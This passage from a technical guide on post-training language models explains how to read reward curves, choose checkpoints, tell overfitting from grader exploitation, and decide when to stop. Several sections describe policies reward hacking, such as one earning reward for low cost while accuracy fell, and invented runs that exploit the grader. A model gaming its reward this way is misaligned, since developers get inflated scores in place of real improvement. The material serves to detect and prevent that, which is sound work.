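| 150 steps, otherwise the same | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, lower β and higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

The configuration with the largest margin and highest accuracy severely damaged the agent. According to Tang, configurations with a positive chosen reward improved the agent, while those with a negative one made it lose abilities it already had. But the tests used the same tasks as the preference pairs, and Tang reports no error bars. Zero is also unlikely to be the right threshold in every setting, since the summarization policies of Rafailov and colleagues improved for a while as their chosen reward fell below zero. A sharp drop in the chosen reward is still worth investigating, because neither the margin nor the accuracy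 would reveal it.

Margins can be more informative in *on-policy* DPO, where the policy generates the responses for new preference pairs as training proceeds. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes a run in which the margin between accepted and rejected responses grew and then fell sharply. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the largest margin to avoid a later stage in which the policy's answers became too similar. On a fixed set of training pairs, the margin might have kept growing and not revealed the problem.

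## Deciding when to stop and what to change

Developers use reward curves to decide which version of the policy to keep and what to change in the next run. The procedure is the same for DPO and reinforcement learning, except that with DPO, developers first have to sample answers and score them with an outside grader.

### The procedure in order

1. Fix the training, validation and test prompts before the run starts, and write down the rule for choosing a checkpoint. In *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models interpret implied meaning, the researchers generated fresh selection examples and removed any that appeared in the training data. They scored every checkpoint on the same examples and kept the best one, without looking at the test benchmarks.

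2. Record gains over the starting model, using the same script for both. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that beat its starting model by 16.7 points when it always picked the most probable token. When both models could reason before answering, it was 23.6 points worse.

3. Save checkpoints at regular intervals, along with their responses, and rescore them with a held-out grader. If that grader is expensive, the first, middle and last checkpoints are enough to begin with. More checkpoints are worth scoring around the point where the two graders begin to disagree.

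4. Read responses to the same prompts from early and late checkpoints, starting with those on which the graders disagree most. If the reward has several parts, look at each one separately. Verma's search agent kept a steady reward of about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because it was earning more for things like low cost and less for being right.

5. Run a blind human comparison where the curves part. People see answers from the earlier and later checkpoints in random order, without knowing which is which, and preferably without the training rubric. If they prefer the later checkpoint 60% of the time, 100 comparisons give a 95% range of about 50% to 70%, and 400 narrow it to 55% to 65%.

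6. Use the test set once, to compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model. If a disappointing result leads the team to change something and try again, the test set has become a validation set and the team needs a new one.

### Three invented runs

The three runs below are invented. Each has a training gain of 0.40, and all scores use the same scale. Both graders scored the same responses to the validation prompts.

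| Invented run | Training gain | Validation gain | Held-out grader's gain | Prompt gap | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In run 1, the policy overfitted to its training prompts. Half of the training gain disappeared on new prompts, but nearly all of the remaining gain also appeared in the held-out grader's scores. The main uncertainty is whether the two graders share an error. If both overrate long answers, some of the 0.19 gain is not a real improvement.

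About 60% of run 2's validation gain (0.23 of 0.38) does not appear in the held-out grader's scores, yet the run looks excellent on a dashboard that shows only training and validation reward. The most likely explanation is reward hacking that works on any prompt. The held-out grader could also be too harsh, or could miss a real improvement that the training grader detects, so this run needs the human comparison most.

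Run 3 has both problems, and the table doesn't show how they are related. Developers can find out by having the held-out grader also score the responses to the training prompts. If it measures a gain of 0.24 there, against 0.12 on the validation prompts, the policy has improved more on the prompts it was trained on, which is ordinary overfitting. If it measures only 0.13, the policy has improved about equally on both sets, and the extra training reward comes from the training grader's errors on particular training prompts. More prompts would help in either case, but in the second a better training grader might close both gaps.

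Run 2 has the highest validation reward, but run 1 scores highest on the held-out grader, even though it has by far the largest prompt gap. With a few hundred prompts, the difference between 0.19 and 0.15 could be noise. Comparing the two policies prompt by prompt would be more precise than comparing their averages.

### Interventions that separate the causes

A gap suggests a cause, and changing one thing at a time can test that cause. The simplest tests keep the number of training steps fixed, because a shorter run gives the policy less opportunity both to overfit and to exploit the grader.

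| Change | If the policy overfitted to its prompts | If the policy exploited the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many prompts, same number of steps | The prompt gap shrinks and the held-out grader's gain rises | Both gaps stay about the same |
| A better training grader, same prompts and steps | The prompt gap stays about the same | The grader gap shrinks and the held-out grader's gain rises |
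| Fewer steps | The prompt gap shrinks | The grader gap shrinks |

With four times as many prompts and the same number of steps, training makes a quarter as many passes over the prompts. *Forking* (2026) reports that, as expected, the gap between training and validation loss shrinks as the training set grows and reopens with repeated training on a small set. These results are for models that learn to predict text. Its test of data from reinforcement learning also used text prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about policies that generate their own responses.

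Direct evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that moderate repetition does little harm. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) kept total training on math problems fixed and varied how often each problem was repeated. Performance depended mainly on the number of steps, and clear overfitting appeared at 100 passes. *Prompt replay* (2026) found about the same performance when prompts could return every second step as when they had to wait 20 steps, although the researchers had expected overfitting with the shorter wait. The method limited how often it could reuse each prompt, which may have helped. Stopping early to limit repetition could therefore give up gains, and new prompts are the safer remedy if a team can get them.

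Testing a better training grader requires a third grader that neither policy trained against. If the team starts training against its held-out grader, that grader is no longer independent. The team should also check that the held-out grader's gain rises. If run 2's gap fell from 0.23 to 0.05 but the held-out gain stayed at 0.15, the new training grader would overscore the policy less, but the policy would be no better.

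Some changes affect both gaps:

- If the reward model's comparisons used the same prompts as the policy's training, a better reward model can shrink the prompt gap too.
- New prompts on unfamiliar subjects can widen the grader gap, because the reward model may know little about the answers they produce.
- A stronger KL penalty can shrink both gaps, along with the real improvement.

One run of each kind may not be enough. Verma uses a standard formula for the number needed:

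runs of each kind ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs, and Δ is the difference to detect with 95% confidence and 80% probability. Verma's σ was about 0.05, so detecting a fall in the prompt gap from 0.20 to 0.10 takes about 4 runs of each kind. Detecting a change of 0.05 takes 16, and detecting a change of 0.02 takes 98, which is more than most teams can run. For small effects, it is usually better to reduce the noise or accept that the cause is unknown.

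### When to stop

Amazon Web Services' *Monitoring RFT training* gives four reasons to stop: the model has reached its target, the reward has leveled off, validation performance is getting worse, or the budget has run out. For overfitting, it recommends a shorter run, more training data with more variety, and regularization, meaning settings that discourage extreme changes to the model. These are reasonable responses to run 1, but none would repair run 2's grader, and run 2 might not trigger the validation rule.

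A flat reward is also ambiguous. In Verma's runs, training reward lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so stopping after ten flat steps would have been premature. Verma recommends checking how many prompts produce responses that all receive the same reward. If few do, it makes sense to wait, but if most do, the policy has little to learn from and the data or reward needs changing. The estimate of the lag comes from one practitioner's projects, so other teams would have to measure their own.

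Other stopping rules use evidence from outside the reward. *EvalStop* (2026) stops RLHF runs based on separate evaluation scores. In a simulated mix of healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were hacking, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far more false alarms, and waiting for the loss to level off missed about half of the hacking runs. The researchers had not yet tested the method on real training runs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to stop a real training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy won more comparisons than one trained with a KL penalty. For rubric-based training, the self-internalization gap is another signal.

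Stopping late wastes compute, but it doesn't have to make the final model worse if the team has kept earlier checkpoints. A practical rule is to stop when the held-out grader's gain has not improved for several evaluations and then choose among the saved checkpoints.

### The best checkpoint looks better than it is

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service saves a checkpoint at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest validation reward. Selecting checkpoints this way biases their scores upward, because the highest scores usually reflect luck as well as quality.

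Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest score will be about 0.031 too high on average. The second-highest will be 0.020 too high and the third-highest 0.013. With 30 checkpoints, the highest score would be 0.041 too high on average.

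Chance also affects which checkpoint scores highest. If one of the ten is truly better than the others by 0.02, it gets the highest score only about a third of the time. Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts helps, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores and mostly preserves their ranking. The calculation above covers only the error that differs between checkpoints.

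Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 training runs. They split the evaluation questions in half and chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from luck. In related tests on math, a larger validation set improved the choice, but even about 300 examples produced no clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint.

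The last checkpoint is often a sensible choice in supervised runs like these. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing among ten reinforcement learning checkpoints. The researchers trained three small models on grade-school math and tested the chosen checkpoints on harder problems. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over three training runs.

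| How the team chose the checkpoint | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Falcon3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training reward | 19.7 | 75.4 | 18.5 |
| Highest validation reward | 21.5 | 75.4 | 18.2 |
| Last checkpoint | 21.0 | 75.1 | 17.5 |
| Highest reward on the training prompts the model was least certain about | 20.3 | 75.4 | 20.2 |

Validation reward was the best guide for one model, tied with others on the second model, and ranked third of four on the last. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so the results don't show which guide is best.

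Reward hacking makes it riskier to follow OpenAI's rule and keep the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with a weak judge, the validation reward peaked at or near the end, long after the score on an outside benchmark had begun to fall, so the rule would probably have discarded the best checkpoints. OpenAI's service lets customers pause a job, which produces a checkpoint they can evaluate on other data before continuing. Pausing at planned intervals lets them score earlier versions with the held-out grader.

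When several checkpoints score within the margin of error of each other, the one with the lowest KL divergence is a reasonable choice, because the reward model is more likely to be accurate on responses close to its training data.

### When both curves fall

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents software for grading with rubrics, includes an experiment that shows a decline overfitting alone can't explain. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. They used 321 prompts for training and 81 for validation, and made five passes through the training prompts in 50 steps.

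The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. The validation score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, but by step 45 it had fallen to 0.629, well below the starting model's score.

This policy's training reward fell, which suggests that the updates themselves had become harmful. A policy that had only overfitted, or had learned to exploit the judge, would still earn a high reward on its training prompts. Other measurements fit that explanation. Average response length almost doubled between the third and fifth passes, and entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are, fell from 1.0 to 0.3 over the run. The reported KL divergence stayed below 0.003, so it showed no obvious sign of the problem.

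Amazon Web Services' rule would have stopped this run, but it treats any decline in validation performance as overfitting. A team that accepted that diagnosis might have spent its money on more prompts. A better first test would be to repeat the run with the same prompts and a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller. If harmful updates caused the decline, training and validation reward should both take longer to fall. Some overfitting may also have occurred, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not run an experiment that could distinguish it from the effect of harmful updates.

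The same run illustrates selection bias. Rao and Callison-Burch reported step 25 because it had the highest validation score of the ten versions they checked. They measured its gain of 0.039 on the same prompts they had used to choose it. Their reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for that gain. If all nine trained checkpoints had been equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would have inflated the measured gain by about 0.025. The real bias was probably smaller, because errors at neighboring checkpoints tend to be similar and some checkpoints were clearly worse.

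Rao and Callison-Burch then generated new responses and had a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, grade them. The gain fell to 0.023 and was not statistically significant. Perfect scores rose from 25 to 26, compared with 21 to 30 under the original judge. This check reused the 81 validation prompts, so it could not remove any luck that came from the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that this would have required a separate test set.

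### When validation loss and validation reward disagree

Validation loss can also be a poor guide to when to stop. In InstructGPT's supervised stage, it got worse while the reward model's score and human ratings improved, so Ouyang and colleagues chose the final supervised model by its reward model score on the validation set. They used the same score to choose checkpoints of two comparison models and to choose among instructions that two of the researchers had written for GPT-3. For their main evaluation, they relied on human ratings.

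Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of the same disagreement in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on worked solutions containing long chains of reasoning, and compared runs with the same number of updates. With 51,200 updates, Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2% on three difficult benchmarks after one pass through 51,200 solutions, and 38.8% after 32 passes through 1,600 of them. Validation loss rose substantially with more passes, so a team that chose the model with the lowest validation loss would have chosen one of the weakest.

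This is partly because the model learned from repetition to finish its responses. After one pass, only 24% of its responses ended before the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes.

More repetition stopped improving accuracy once the models could predict nearly every word of their training solutions, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using that as a signal to stop training. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29.1% accuracy after 8 passes and fell to 12.4% by 128. Its validation reward, measured on its own answers, could have shown that decline.

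Chang and colleagues found the same weakness in validation loss when they used it to choose checkpoints. In their 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the final checkpoint.

Validation loss can still be useful when reinforcement learning comes next. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that more passes of supervised training steadily improved a model's immediate performance but reduced how much it could gain from later reinforcement learning. Higher validation loss after the supervised stage was strongly associated with smaller gains from reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest ruling out any supervised model that has both lower performance and higher validation loss than another candidate.
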